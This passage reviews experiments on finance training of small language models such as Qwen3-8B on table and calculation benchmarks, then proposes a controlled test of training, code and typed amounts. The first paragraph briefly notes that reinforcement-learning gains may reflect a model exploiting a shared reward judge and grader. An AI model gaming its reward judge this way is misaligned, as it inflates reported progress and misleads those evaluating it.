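Switching to a newer general model can help more than finance training. In the table above, without finance training, Qwen3-8B scores 5.6 to 7.6 percentage points higher than Qwen2.5-7B, while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B added 1.7 to 5.1 points. The same fine-tuning slightly lowered Qwen3-8B's scores. Reinforcement learning then raised them to 1.1 to 2.2 points above those of Qwen3-8B without finance training. That gain is uncertain because the same judge gave the rewards and graded the tests, so any wrong answers it tends to accept would count as improvement.

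More training on calculations did not necessarily help either. When Cao's team added 545 worked table calculations to the fine-tuning data, Qwen3-8B's FinQA score fell to 63.0% and its TAT-QA score to 79.8%. The team attributes the drop to the small number of added examples. But these were a tiny part of a collection of about 318,000, so such a large drop may have another cause, such as chance variation between training runs.

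Newer models aren't always better. The study of 5,000 annual reports found that a newer Gemini version made more mistakes in some areas. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B scored 21.6% on Lee's one-product questions in English, far below the older Qwen2.5-7B's 60.5%. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B led by 66.2% to 60.6%. The quick reversal suggests that Qwen3-8B could already solve many of the problems but had not given its answers in the expected form.

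The models in these training experiments have at most 14 billion parameters, and the newest date from 2025. Frontier models from late 2026 make far fewer errors before any finance training, so the training may have less to correct.

### A test of training, code and typed data together

None of these studies compares training, code and typed data on the same questions. Dong's team asked for a program and a scale in its prompts but did not vary either requirement. Lee's team tested fine-tuning with and without a calculator, but not the calculator alone. Neither team gave the models amounts with the currency and scale already attached.

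A suitable experiment would test all eight combinations of three choices: a model with or without the additional training, calculation in text or in code, and ordinary tables or typed amounts whose labels a program had copied from the source. It would use the same questions for every combination, about companies absent from the training data. Graders would separately count errors in scale, currency, percentage form, rounding and choice of line.

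Some tables should appear twice, with only the unit in the header changed from thousands to millions. A model that uses the header will give an amount 1,000 times larger for the second version, while one that has only learned the usual scale will give the same amount for both.

The test would need about 2,300 questions per combination to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in scale errors from 2% to 1%, if each combination had its own questions. It might need fewer if the combinations shared questions. Repeating the test on the next version of the same model would show whether the training was still worth its cost.
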